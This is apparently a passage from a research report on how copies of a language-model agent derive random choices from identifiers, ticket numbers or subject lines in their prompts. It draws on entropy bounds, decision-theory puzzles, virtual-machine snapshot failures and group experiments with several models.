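GitHub, Jira, Zendesk and ServiceNow number their issues or tickets in sequence. How much variation such a number has depends on what one already knows. The number of a ticket picked at random from last year's 50,000 has a min-entropy of 15.6 bits, but the next ticket's number has almost none for someone who has seen the last one. The threshold rule has no clear meaning for a counter, because a counter has no fixed range to divide by. The remainder rule at 1/3 picks every third ticket, which is the right rate if the agent sees all of them. But if a dispatcher gives tickets to three copies of the agent in turn, one copy receives all the numbers divisible by 3 and acts every time, and the other two never act.

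Dates in the prompt vary even less. According to Ezaki and colleagues, Anthropic's published instructions for its Claude web and mobile apps include the current date. An agent that used only this date as its seed would make the same choice in every conversation that day.

### The value fraction of a UUIDv7

The threshold rule depends almost entirely on the leading digits, and in a UUIDv7 these contain the time. The value fraction is therefore very nearly

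(milliseconds since the start of 1970) / 2⁴⁸

On 25 September 2026, the value fraction of a UUIDv7 was about 1.79 × 10¹² / 2.81 × 10¹⁴, or 1/157. The first digit will be 0 until the year 2527, and the first five digits change only about every three days. The value fraction will not reach 1/3 until about the year 4943, so until then an agent that applies the threshold rule at a target of 1/3 will act on every UUIDv7 it sees. The rule uses none of the identifier's random bits, of which there may be 74.

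The value fraction of a new UUIDv7 passed 0.5% in mid-2014 and will pass 1% in about 2059. Between those dates, the threshold rule always acts on a new UUIDv7 if the target is 1% and never does if the target is 0.5%.

Ezaki and colleagues tested this prediction in their third study. They created UUIDv7s for three dates, 32 for each, which differed only in their random bits. Single agents received the group task from the first study with targets of 1/120, 1/145, 1/170 and 1/220. Because the value fraction rises with the date, the threshold rule predicts a staircase:

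| Date of creation | Value fraction | Target 1/120 | Target 1/145 | Target 1/170 | Target 1/220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2016 | 1/194 | acts | acts | acts | does not act |
| 25 September 2026 | 1/157 | acts | acts | does not act | does not act |
| 1 January 2036 | 1/135 | acts | does not act | does not act | does not act |

Changing both the date and the target makes this a strong test, because a model that simply tended to participate when given a UUIDv7, or that participated more often at higher targets, would not produce this pattern.

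GPT-6 Sol matched the prediction in all twelve combinations when the identifiers had no hyphens. It participated in 95% of answers where the value fraction was below the target and in 0.5% where it was above. At a target of 1/145, an agent should participate less than 1% of the time, but this model almost always participated with identifiers from 2026 and almost never with those from 2036. If it kept to the rule, it would switch from almost always participating to almost never doing so with new identifiers in mid-2031, without any change to the model or the prompt.

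Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a weaker effect in the same direction, with participation rates of 41% and 0%. Ezaki and colleagues had predicted 90% and 13% from its answers in the first study, which used targets from 1/5 to 1/2. The model may treat targets below 1% differently. GPT-6 Luna had mixed the two rules, and its participation rates on either side of the target differed by 27 percentage points.

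Adding hyphens to the same identifiers changed the results, even though it did not change their values. GPT-6 Sol still never participated above the target, but it participated in only 38% of its answers below the target. The model may identify a UUIDv7 more easily when it has hyphens, and then take random digits from elsewhere in it because it starts with a timestamp. Reasoning summaries from a later study, with a different task, fit this explanation. For hyphenated UUIDv7s, 73% of the returned summaries mentioned time or the version number and 95% mentioned final digits. Without hyphens, the shares were 8% and 27%, and most summaries mentioned leading digits instead. This is weak evidence, because GPT-6 Sol returned summaries for only 37 of 96 answers in each format.

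### How much a random string can guarantee

Strings that models make up have no fixed timestamp at the front, and their digits are not perfectly random. Misaki and Akiba proved two bounds on how far choices based on such a string can be from evenly distributed. Each bound is the sum of a term that depends on the string and a term that depends only on the number of answers, K. The second term is the same in both bounds and accounts for the fact that even perfect dice rarely give exactly equal counts. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

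One bound is for hashing. It assumes that at each position, whatever the earlier characters were, every character of the alphabet has a probability of at least δ. Characters may therefore depend on the ones before them, as they do in a language model's output, but none may ever become impossible. The bound also assumes that someone picks the hash function at random from a family in which two different strings get the same result with a probability of at most 1/M, where M is the number of options. For strings of n characters from an alphabet of A, the distance from an even choice, averaged over the family, is then at most

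(√M / 2) × c^(n/2), where c = (1 − (A − 1)δ)² + (A − 1)δ²

Here c is the highest possible probability, under the assumption, that two separate draws of a character match. For example, if each of 16 characters always has a probability of at least 0.03, the most likely character can have a probability of up to 0.55, which is a heavy bias, and c is 0.316. Even then, the formula gives only 0.003 for three options and ten characters. The guarantee for a single hash function is weaker than the guarantee for the average, and it holds only with a chosen probability. For a probability of 95%, the formula's result must be multiplied by 20.

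The proof uses the leftover hash lemma, a more general result that connects the bound to min-entropy. For any input with a min-entropy of H bits, the average distance is at most ½ × √(M × 2^(−H)). With three options (M = 3), 13 bits are enough to bring the average distance below 0.01, which is slightly more than three random hexadecimal digits contain.

The other bound is for adding up the character codes and taking the remainder after division by M. It assumes that the characters are independent of each other, which is a stricter condition. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the remainder of character i and an even distribution. If M is a prime number, the first term is

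(√(M − 1) / 2) × 2d₁ × 2d₂ × … × 2dₙ

For three options and ten characters, all at the same distance, this gives:

- at a distance of 0.1: (√2 / 2) × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000007
- at a distance of 0.4: (√2 / 2) × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.076

For example, the distance is 0.4 when one remainder has a probability of 0.73 and the other two have 0.13 each. If all ten characters had these probabilities, the sum's remainder would be within 0.004 of an even distribution, so the bound is conservative. At distances of 0.5 or more, the bound is useless because every factor is at least 1, so lengthening the string doesn't lower it.

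Adding characters together makes the remainder more evenly distributed because each independent character shifts it by an unpredictable amount. If one character's remainder is uniform and independent of the rest, the sum's remainder is uniform too, however biased the other characters are.

Misaki and Akiba checked their assumptions on 5,000 strings from DeepSeek-R1, averaging about 45 characters. The assumption for hashing roughly held, although after some characters the rarest next character was only about a tenth as likely as under an even distribution. For the sum, they compared the codes of characters one, two and three places apart, using remainders after division by 2, 3 and 9. The distances from independence ranged from 0.004 to 0.065, so the characters in each pair were almost independent.

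Independence between pairs is not enough for the second bound, though. For example, an order number may end in a check digit chosen so that all the digits add up to a multiple of 3. The other digits can be perfectly random, and any two digits can be independent, but the sum always leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3.

Variation within a string is also different from variation between strings. A long, complicated string has a min-entropy of 0 if it is the same every time, so it cannot randomize a choice between options. Misaki and Akiba had a model write 100 strings in a row at temperature 0 and found that longer reasoning made the text harder to compress. They describe such strings as high-entropy, but a second copy with the same prompt would write the same strings at that temperature, apart from noise in the server hardware.

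### Why the bounds fail for structured identifiers

The bounds describe strings that a model generates anew for each answer and in which every position is random. Once the date is known, the first digits of a UUIDv7 are certain, so the lowest probability δ is 0, c is 1, and the hashing bound stays at √M/2 for any length. For three options, the bound is 0.87, which guarantees nothing because the distance cannot exceed 0.67.

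Other rules can still work on a UUIDv7. If its tail has 74 random bits, the leftover hash lemma still applies to a hash of the whole identifier, and the result would be extremely even. A sum of all the digits would also work, because the fixed digits only shift it by a constant. The threshold rule fails because the random digits come too late in the identifier to affect the result.

Snowflake IDs and ticket numbers contain no random digits. The second term of the bounds also fails, because it requires the K strings to be independent draws, and each number in a sequence follows from the last. Hashing the numbers could make the choices look irregular, but the input would still be a known sequence.

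### Subject lines as seeds

Ordinary text can also be a seed. Before they used identifiers, Ezaki and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which the only possible seed in the prompt was the irrelevant subject line about stationery. All of them used GPT-6 Sol and the group task, with a target of 1/3.

The first experiment, with 10,240 requests in Japanese, put the copies into groups of four. The copies in a group either all had the same subject line or each had a different one. The experiment measured the group loss, (f − q)², which the task asks the agents to keep small. If the model bases its choice on the subject line, a shared line should make the copies agree and raise the loss. Sharing the line did raise the loss when the model reasoned, by 0.029 more than when it did not reason (98.3% interval 0.016 to 0.043). For comparison, four independent copies that participate at the target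 rate have an expected loss of 0.056.

Ezaki and colleagues then searched about 20 features of the subject lines for any that correlated with participation. They kept two. One was whether the number of characters in the line was divisible by 3, and the other was whether the numerical code of the first character after the prefix was divisible by 3. In data from an earlier pilot, participation ranged from 11% to 69% across the four combinations of these features.

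GPT-6 Sol used thresholds for identifiers, but both features look like remainder rules, possibly because a line of text, like a ticket number, has no fixed range. However, a search through 20 features can find patterns by chance. The second feature is also doubtful because every line began with one of 32 colour names, and the first character's code was divisible by 3 for only five of them. The model may have responded to those five words rather than to any code. If it did use the code, the choice of colour had at most 5 bits of min-entropy, and with equally likely colours the feature would be present in 16% of lines, far from a third.

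Three further runs tested the features on new subject lines. In the first, the participation rate was 43 percentage points higher for Japanese lines with at least one of the features than for lines with neither. The difference disappeared when reasoning was off, and also when the prompt and subject line were in English, as Ezaki and colleagues had predicted.

The second and third runs went less well. They confirmed that the model's choices depended on Japanese subject lines, but four other predictions failed:

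- Participation did not clearly vary between Chinese subject lines.
- It did not clearly vary more between Chinese lines than between German ones.
- The effect did not follow the language of the subject line as opposed to that of the prompt.
- In the third run, it was not clearly stronger in Japanese than with an English prompt.

Two weaker predictions held. The features had a small effect of 9 percentage points in Chinese and when an English prompt contained a Japanese subject line. In Korean, German and English, the effect was close to zero. The effect may also depend on the wording. The variation between lines remained when the researchers paraphrased the Japanese prompt, but was no longer clear when they restructured it. The restructuring changed several things at once, so it is unclear from this run which of them mattered.

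The failed predictions show how hard it is to predict a choice based on free text. Subject lines could still influence choices in other languages, because the model could be using features that nobody tested. When identifiers are available, the model seems to use them instead of text as a seed. In the same pilot, reasoning increased the extra loss from sharing a piece of text by 0.026 when the copies had no identifiers, but this effect disappeared when each copy had its own identifier.

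## When copies draw independently, identically or in opposition

Even if every copy has its own identifier, the copies may not choose independently. Leave sampler noise aside for a moment, so that a copy's choice depends only on its input. The copies then make varied, independent choices if three conditions hold:

1. The digits that the rule reads can differ between copies.
2. Those digits vary independently, so knowing one copy's digits does not help anyone guess another's.
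3. The rule does not cancel the differences.

Random UUIDv4s meet all three conditions under both the threshold rule and the remainder rule. UUIDv7s fail the first condition under the threshold rule because they differ only in digits that the rule does not use.

Ticket numbers can fail the third condition. When 30 servers share a database, each may number its tickets in steps of 30 so that no two servers issue the same number. One server's tickets could then be 1,007, 1,037 and 1,067. Because 30 is a multiple of 3, these numbers all leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and the remainder rule gives all the copies the same answer.

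Consecutive tickets fail the second condition, but with the opposite result. Of the tickets 1,007, 1,008 and 1,009, only 1,008 is divisible by 3, so only one of the three copies acts. If the first number is equally likely to leave any remainder when divided by 3, each copy acts a third of the time, but copies with consecutive tickets never act together.

| What two copies read (target 1/3) | Rule | Chance that both act | Choices |
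|---|---|---|---|
| Two random identifiers | either | 1/9 | independent |
| The same random identifier | either | 1/3 | identical |
| Ticket numbers 30 apart | remainder | 1/3 | identical |
| Two new UUIDv7s | threshold | 1 | both always act |
| Consecutive ticket numbers | remainder | 0 | opposed |

Any number of copies can agree perfectly, but the copies in a large group cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. Count acting as 1 and not acting as 0, and let v be the variance of each copy's choice and c the covariance between any two. Among n copies, the number that act has variance nv + n(n − 1)c. This cannot be negative, so the correlation c/v is at least −1/(n − 1). Three copies with consecutive tickets reach this limit, because v is 2/9 and c is −1/9, which gives a correlation of −1/2. For ten copies, the limit is −1/9.

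The best pattern depends on the task. The two taxis described by Emmons and colleagues earn most when they make opposite choices. If their number plates are consecutive, they could always split up by following a rule that sends even plates to work and odd plates home.

### Identical inputs with sampler noise

Sampler noise lets copies with the same input differ, but only to a limited extent. Let p(x) be the probability that a copy acts on input x. Each copy has its own sampler noise, so two copies that both receive x both act with probability p(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both act is

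q² + (variance of p(x))

where q is now the overall rate at which a copy acts. Independent copies would both act with probability q², so the variance of p(x) measures the excess agreement. Because it is never negative, copies that share an input can never be in opposition. They are independent only if p(x) is the same for every input, which means that the input does not affect the odds at all.

Without sampler noise, p(x) is always 0 or 1. The variance is then q(1 − q), the highest possible value, and the copies always agree. Telling them to choose independently cannot change this, because the instruction is also part of the shared input. Only noise from the server hardware could make their choices differ.

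Adding a little noise does little to stop copies with the same identifier from acting together. If each copy acts with probability 0.9 on the lowest third of identifiers and 0.05 on the rest, it acts a third of the time overall. But four copies with the same identifier all act together 22% of the time, compared with 1.2% for four independent copies.

### The absent-minded driver

A puzzle from decision theory lets us compare the payoffs of these patterns when one rule must govern two decisions. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), a driver is heading home on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (a payoff of 0), the second leads home (4), and driving past both leads to a motel (1). The driver cannot tell the exits apart and will not remember having passed one.

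Imperfect recall is a natural assumption for software. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that it is usually clear what an AI agent will remember, while human memory is harder to predict. Piccione and Rubinstein also mention Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the decision maker is an organization of many agents who share the same interests and act at different times. Copies of a model following the same prompt fit this description.

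The driver wants to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second. Without randomness or a way to tell the intersections apart, he has to do the same thing at both, so he gets 0 if he plans to exit and 1 if he plans to continue.

Now let him choose at random. Imagine that he has a draw ready for each intersection, even if he never reaches the second. Let m be the probability that a given draw tells him to continue, and c the probability that both do. He gets home if the first draw says continue and the second says exit, which has probability m − c. His expected payoff is therefore

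4(m − c) + c = 4m − 3c

The link between the two draws determines c:

- **One shared seed.** Suppose the driver bases his choice on his own number plate, which is the same at both intersections. Then c = m and the payoff is 4m − 3m = m, which is at most 1.
- **Independent seeds.** If he makes a fresh draw at each intersection, c = m² and the payoff is 4m − 3m². Its slope, 4 − 6m, is zero at m = 2/3, where the payoff is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. A fair coin at each intersection gives 1.25.
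- **An alternating mark.** Suppose one intersection has a red sign and the other a blue one, with both orders equally likely. The driver exits at red and continues at blue. Then m = 1/2 and c = 0, so the payoff is 2. He gets home in one order and ends up in the disastrous area in the other.

Adding randomness to the mark does not help. If the driver continues with probability a at red and b at blue, his average payoff over the two orders is 2a + 2b − 3ab. For any fixed b, this is linear in a, so it is highest at a = 0 or a = 1, and the same holds for b. Never continuing gives 0, always continuing gives 1, and continuing at only one colour gives 2.

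The driver can't tell from the mark which intersection he has reached. The mark helps only because it is certain to differ between the two, whereas independent draws often come out the same. A counter that goes up by one between the intersections would work equally well if he chose by whether the number was odd or even. If he knew which mark came first, he would always get home and earn 4. *The Absent-Minded Driver Problem Redux* (Kak, 2017) also concludes that choosing differently at successive exits beats using one fixed probability.

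### Planning the odds in advance or on the road

Piccione and Rubinstein called the example a paradox because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan even though he has learned nothing new. Suppose he cannot randomize and has planned to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he considers it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. His plan is worth only 1, so he wants to exit.

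Randomizing does not remove the conflict. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, so when he reaches an intersection, he should assign a probability of 3/5 to it being the first. If he then recalculates the best probability of continuing, he gets 1/3. The only probability that recalculating leaves unchanged is 4/9, with an expected payoff of just 32/27, or about 1.19.

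In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied that the considerations at the two stages differ but do not conflict. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, they added that the best decision when planning is also the best one on the road.

Piccione and Rubinstein worked out a version of this reasoning after discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson. At an intersection, the driver controls only the choice he makes there, so he should take his behaviour at the other intersection as given. Suppose he will continue there with probability 2/3:

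- Exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing now is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The two options are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. The recalculation that gave 1/3 also applied the new odds at a later intersection, but not at an earlier one he might already have passed. Piccione and Rubinstein did not consider the matter settled, and found both ways of reasoning appealing but neither valid in every case. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a response to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) explained that they had originally aimed to expose problems in the usual model of such decisions.

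All sides agree that 2/3 is the best probability to fix in advance. A developer who writes the odds into a prompt fixes them in advance. An agent that works out its own odds during a task is more like the driver on the road, and could reason its way to a worse policy.

### Mixed and behavioural strategies

In game theory, a player using a mixed strategy draws once at the outset to select a complete plan for every decision, while a player using a behavioural strategy makes a fresh draw at each decision. Copies that all take their seed from the same record identifier are using a mixed strategy, while copies that each have their own random identifier are using a behavioural one.

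The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs of its plans, so it cannot be higher than the payoff of the best plan. With one shared seed, the driver can only randomize between "always exit" and "always continue", so the expected payoff is never more than 1.

Harold Kuhn published a proof in 1953 that the two kinds of strategy can achieve the same results if the players have perfect recall, meaning that they never forget what they knew or did. In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review how this equivalence can fail in either direction without perfect recall.

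The driver can do better by randomising than by following any fixed plan. Piccione and Rubinstein call a problem absent-minded if a decision maker can face the same decision twice in one run without being able to tell. They prove Isbell's result that, with a single decision maker, a behavioural strategy can beat every fixed plan only in such a problem. If each decision comes up at most once per run, the expected payoff is a weighted sum of the probabilities at that decision, so the decision maker loses nothing by always choosing the option with the largest weight. If a decision repeats, the payoff contains a squared term, such as the driver's 3m², and an intermediate probability can be best. The taxis' payoff, 1 + 2p(1 − p), also has a squared term because one rule governs both taxis.

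In the other case, each decision comes up only once, but one decision maker does not know what another has seen or done. A mixed strategy can then do everything a behavioural strategy can, and it can also link the decisions, because they all follow from the same draw. Linking them can help a team a lot when it faces an opponent, but a single decision maker without an opponent gains nothing from it, since some fixed plan is just as good.

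### When a shared seed helps

Suppose n copies must all pick the same option out of k. If each copy picks at random, the first can choose anything and each of the others matches it with probability 1/k, so they succeed with probability (1/k)^(n−1). For four copies and three options, this is 1/27, or 3.7%. If all the copies apply the same rule to the same seed, they always succeed.

Copies could also make the same choice without a seed, by always taking the first option on the list. A shared seed is useful when their choices have to match each other but vary from one occasion to the next. For example, an operator may want to record 1% of the requests that pass through five services. If each service decided independently, all five would record the same request only once in ten billion requests. Basing all five decisions on the same random value would give the operator complete records of 1%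 of requests. Ezaki and colleagues cite draft standards for software tracing that use a common random value in this way.

Shared randomness is most valuable against an opponent. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) describes a game in which an opponent secretly picks one of k options. Each member of a team of n then picks an option, and the team wins only if every member matches the opponent.

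The opponent knows the team's strategy but not the results of its draws, so a team that always picks the first option never wins. If the n members choose independently among k options, their best strategy is to give each option an equal chance, and they win with probability (1/k)^n. If a single hidden draw decides for all of them, they win with probability 1/k. With four members and three options, sharing the draw raises the team's chance of winning 27-fold, from 1/81 to 1/3.

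No game has a larger ratio than this. *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) calls the ratio the price of uncorrelation and proves that it is at most k^(n−1) when payoffs are between 0 and 1. The proof includes a strategy for a team that loses its shared signal. One member keeps the frequencies from the shared plan, and every other member chooses with equal probability among the actions the plan ever gives them.

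The more obvious replacement, in which every member keeps its old frequencies and draws independently, gives no useful guarantee, according to *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2019). Copies of an agent can therefore each choose at the right rates and still produce a bad result for the team if their choices are not linked in the right way.

Schulman and Vazirani give an example with two teams, here of four members each, in which every member picks 0 or 1. If only one team is unanimous, it wins. If both are unanimous, one team wins when their numbers match and the other wins when they differ. If neither is unanimous, the game is a tie. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Suppose the team that wins on a match has to fix its odds first. If its members all use one hidden coin flip, it breaks even on average. If each member flips a separate coin, the rival can play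 four 0s, and the team wins only if all its coins come up 0, with probability 1/16. It then loses 0.875 per game on average, and no other odds for the separate coins would do better.

Schulman and Vazirani credit *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) with the main result on teams that face a single opponent. When team members have no shared signal and choose their moves independently, using the odds that are best for the team, the opponent has a reply that produces an equilibrium. Neither the opponent nor any one team member can then gain by changing strategy alone.

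A shared seed can also hide a message. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, one team member sees a random bit and publicly announces a single bit. A teammate and an opponent both hear the announcement and try to guess the original bit. The team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. Without shared randomness, the announcement helps both listeners equally, and the team can win only a quarter of the time. If the two teammates flip a coin together beforehand, they can agree to reverse the announcement whenever it lands tails. The teammate then always knows the bit, while the opponent can only guess, so the team wins half the time.

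In both examples, the shared seed must be hidden from the opponent. An identifier the opponent can read does not help the team if the opponent also knows the rule.

A seed that the team shares in advance also cannot pass on what a member learns later. Celli and Gatti show this by adding a spy to the matching game. The spy sees the opponent's choice but does not pick an option. With four other members and three options, the team always wins if the spy can send messages. It wins a third of the time if the members only share a seed, and one time in 81 if they choose independently. These games are built to show the worst case. In randomly generated games, Celli and Gatti found that teams lost very little when they couldn't communicate.

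### Seeds that coincide by accident

Copies can also end up with the same seed by accident. Suppose ten copies start at random moments and each takes the seconds on the clock as its seed. The first can have any of the 60 values, the second avoids it with probability 59/60, the third avoids both with probability 58/60, and so on. The chance that at least two copies share a seed is

1 − (59/60 × 58/60 × … × 51/60) ≈ 0.55

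A match among ten copies is surprisingly likely because they form 45 pairs, each with a 1 in 60 chance of matching. As a rule of thumb, a match becomes more likely than not once the number of copies exceeds about 1.2 times the square root of the number of possible seeds. The number of possible seeds depends only on the digits that a rule reads. If copies use full UUIDv4s, a match becomes likely only with about 2.7 billion billion identifiers, but if they use only the first hexadecimal digit, five copies have a 50% chance of at least one match.

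Independent seeds can match by chance. If ten people each roll a fair 60-sided die, at least two will get the same number 55% of the time. For a single yes-or-no choice, such matches do no harm, because independent copies should sometimes agree.

Matches are a problem when the copies need more variety than their seeds contain. Suppose each of the ten copies picks one of 1,000 files to inspect. If they pick independently and evenly, the chance that two pick the same file is 4.4%. If each derives its pick from the seconds by the same rule, the chance is at least 55%, and at least 940 of the files can never be picked.

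The same problem arises when a copy uses one seed for a long series of choices. Two copies that each make 20 fresh coin flips get the same series about one time in a million. If they compute all 20 flips from the seconds field of a timestamp, they get the same series at least one time in 60.

### Copies resumed from one saved state

Engineers have encountered this problem with virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run inside real ones. An operator can save a virtual machine's entire memory as a snapshot and later start any number of machines from it. The snapshot includes the state of any random number generator, so each machine may generate the same "random" numbers.

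Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, showed that identical draws could break the encryption of web traffic. They took a snapshot of a machine with Firefox open, then restored it twice and visited a different website each time. In all three trials, the browser sent both sites the same secret value, which should have been new for each connection. The values differed if they first moved the mouse by at least 100 pixels, because Firefox added mouse movements to its random number generator.

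Ristenpart and Yilek also tested Apache, a widely used web server program. Before each connection, Apache refreshed its random number generator with the time in seconds, a process number and some of the contents of its memory. The snapshot restored all three, and a restored machine would often accept connections before it had corrected its clock. They restarted the server five times in each of several set-ups and compared all ten pairs of runs. With the virtualization program VirtualBox, the server reused the random number in its digital signatures in all ten pairs. With VMware, another virtualization program, it did so in zero to six pairs, depending on the set-up. Anyone who sees two different messages signed with the same random number can calculate the server's private key.

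The operating system's own generator could also repeat its output. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reports cases in which the Linux generator produced exactly the same bits each time a machine resumed from the same snapshot.

Snapshots have since become attractive for cloud services, because restoring one is much faster than starting a program. In *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), Brooker, Graf and colleagues at Amazon Web Services report restoring small virtual machines in as little as 4 milliseconds. They warn that clones of the same snapshot can produce duplicate UUIDs, so even a random identifier may fail to tell two copies apart. Clones can also overload a server. Programs usually wait a random time before retrying a failed request, but clones with the same generator state may all wait equally long and retry together.

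Fresh randomness in the operating system does not fix this by itself, because many programs run their own generators from a stored seed. Brooker and colleagues compare three ways to make those generators start afresh:

- The operating system can erase a generator's stored state when it suspends the machine. On waking, the generator finds only zeros and fetches a new seed.
- The virtualization software can give each clone a new random 128-bit number, which can itself be the seed.
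- The operating system can increase a counter after each restore. This tells programs to fetch a new seed, but the counter is not a good seed itself, because two clones of one snapshot could both see it rise from 5 to 6.

AI agents can have the same problem without a virtual machine. Suppose an agent writes down a random number early in a task, and its software then starts eight copies from the saved transcript. The number may have come from sampler noise, but all eight copies now share it as input. A choice based on it will be the same in every copy, even if each copy's sampler works normally. To choose independently, the copies would need to draw new numbers after the split.

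Copies that can't make fresh draws can still get different results if their tasks differ. Ristenpart and Yilek proposed hashing the stored random value together with the other inputs to an operation. Copies with the same stored value then get unrelated results when their other inputs differ, but still get the same result when those inputs match.

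## What shared and distinct inputs did to groups of copies

The calculations so far assume that every copy follows its rule exactly. Real copies make mistakes, switch rules and are affected by sampler noise, so Ezaki and colleagues then tested groups of four copies.

The experiment used the group task from the researchers' first study, with a target q of 1/3. The members cannot communicate, and their goal is to keep the group loss, (f − q)², small, where f is the share of members who participate. A member cannot tell from the prompt how many members there are or whether another has the same identifier.

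### Benchmarks for a group of four

Four copies cannot hit a target of 1/3 exactly. The loss is smallest, at 0.007, when one copy participates and f is 1/4. It is 0.028 with two participants, 0.174 with three, 0.444 with four and 0.111 with none. The expected loss depends on how often each outcome occurs.

| How the group chooses | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone assigns exactly one participant | (1/4 − 1/3)² | 0.007 |
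| Each copy participates independently with probability 1/3 | (1/3 × 2/3) / 4 | 0.056 |
| Nobody participates | (0 − 1/3)² | 0.111 |
| One shared draw tells all four to participate with probability 1/3 | 1/3 × 4/9 + 2/3 × 1/9 | 0.222 |

The second row comes from a more general formula. If each copy participates independently with probability p, the expected loss is

p(1 − p)/4 + (p − 1/3)²

The first term is the variance of f, and the second is the squared gap between the average rate and the target. At p = 1/3 the second term vanishes. A slightly lower rate of 5/18 gives a slightly smaller loss of 0.053, because the variance falls by more than the squared gap grows.

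If one shared draw decides for every copy, the expected loss is p × 4/9 + (1 − p) × 1/9, or 1/9 + p/3. This rises with p, so copies that always choose alike do best by never participating. If they use a shared seed to randomize at the target rate, their expected loss is twice what it would be if they never participated.

Sharing a draw adds more expected loss as the group grows. If n copies draw independently, the expected loss is 2/9 divided by n, but if they share one draw, it stays at 2/9. For a hundred copies, the expected loss is 0.002 with independent draws and 0.222 with a shared draw.

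### Six kinds of input

In study 2, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna each did the task in 64 groups of four copies under each of six conditions. Every copy was a separate request to the model. The conditions differed only in the line that identified the copy. One condition omitted the line. In the other five, it contained a random identifier unique to each copy, a random number between 0 and 1, a counter from 1 to 4, a random identifier shared by all four copies, or a UUIDv7. The four UUIDv7s in a group had the same millisecond timestamp and differed only in their random digits.

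| Input | Model | Participation | Group loss | Unanimous groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identifier | GPT-6 Sol | 24% | 0.067 | 39% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0.111 | 100% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 11% | 0.076 | 64% |
| Private random identifiers | GPT-6 Sol | 36% | 0.041 | 13% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30% | 0.047 | 20% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 0.051 | 14% |
| Private random numbers | GPT-6 Sol | 33% | 0.051 | 20% |
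| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33% | 0.051 | 20% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 33% | 0.051 | 20% |
| Counters 1 to 4 | GPT-6 Sol | 57% | 0.075 | 0% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22% | 0.043 | 31% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 44% | 0.062 | 9% |
| One shared random identifier | GPT-6 Sol | 36% | 0.211 | 91% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% | 0.192 | 88% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 0.092 | 33% |
| Private UUIDv7s | GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 0.385 | 78% |
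| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 0.368 | 73% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 42% | 0.060 | 11% |
| *Independent draws at 1/3* | *(expected)* | *33%* | *0.056* | *21%* |

When each copy had its own random identifier or number, all three models did about as well as independent draws. Their results for private numbers are identical because, in all 768 answers, the copy participated exactly when its number was below 1/3. The prompt did not explain what the number was for.

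When copies shared an identifier, nearly all GPT-6 Sol and Gemini groups were unanimous. Independent copies with the same participation rates would have been unanimous in 19% and 22% of groups. The loss was 3.5 to 3.8 times that of independent draws and well above the 0.111 for a group that never participates. An operator who monitored only the participation rate would have missed the problem, because both models still participated about a third of the time.

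Copies that shared an identifier also shared the rest of the prompt, which could have been enough to make them agree. The condition without identifiers tests this, because all four prompts were identical there as well. In that condition, GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous in 39% of cases, close to the 33% expected from independent copies at its participation rate. Its copies agreed when they shared an identifier because they could base the same choice on it. Gemini never participated without an identifier, so its results don't show whether the rest of the prompt would have been enough to make its copies agree.

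The UUIDv7s were all different, but this did not help GPT-6 Sol or Gemini. At a target of 1/3, a copy that applies the threshold rule to any current UUIDv7 will participate. Nearly all the copies therefore participated, and the loss approached 0.444, its value when every copy participates.

GPT-6 Luna's choices had depended less on the identifier in study 1, so sharing one harmed its groups less. The model also did well with UUIDv7s, possibly because it sometimes follows the remainder rule, which uses their random digits.

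Ezaki and colleagues made two forecasts before running the groups. The first applied each model's participation rates from study 1 to the new identifiers, with separate rates for identifiers on which each rule gives a yes or a no. The second ignored the identifiers' values and used only the model's overall participation rate and how much that rate varied between identifiers. Both came close to the loss for a shared identifier. For GPT-6 Sol with UUIDv7s, the first forecast a loss of 0.376, which was nearly right, and the second forecast 0.191. Across the three conditions with random identifiers or UUIDv7s, the first forecast gave the observed results of GPT-6 Sol and Gemini about 2.2 times as much probability per group as the second. Tests of single copies can therefore predict how a group will behave if the rule carries over to the group's inputs.

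### Telling correlation from bias

A high loss can come from the wrong average rate or from copies that choose alike. For four copies, the loss divides into three parts:

loss = (p̄ − q)² + (1/16) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (2/16) × Σ cov(i, j)

Here pᵢ is the participation rate of the copy in position i, p̄ is the average of the four rates, and the last sum covers the six pairs of copies. The first part is the squared bias, the second is the variance the group would have if the copies chose independently, and the third is the contribution of the covariance between copies.

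| Input | Model | Squared bias | Independent variance | Covariance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private identifiers | GPT-6 Sol | < 0.001 | 0.057 | −0.016 | 0.041 |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | < 0.001 | 0.052 | −0.006 | 0.047 |
| | GPT-6 Luna | < 0.001 | 0.057 | −0.006 | 0.051 |
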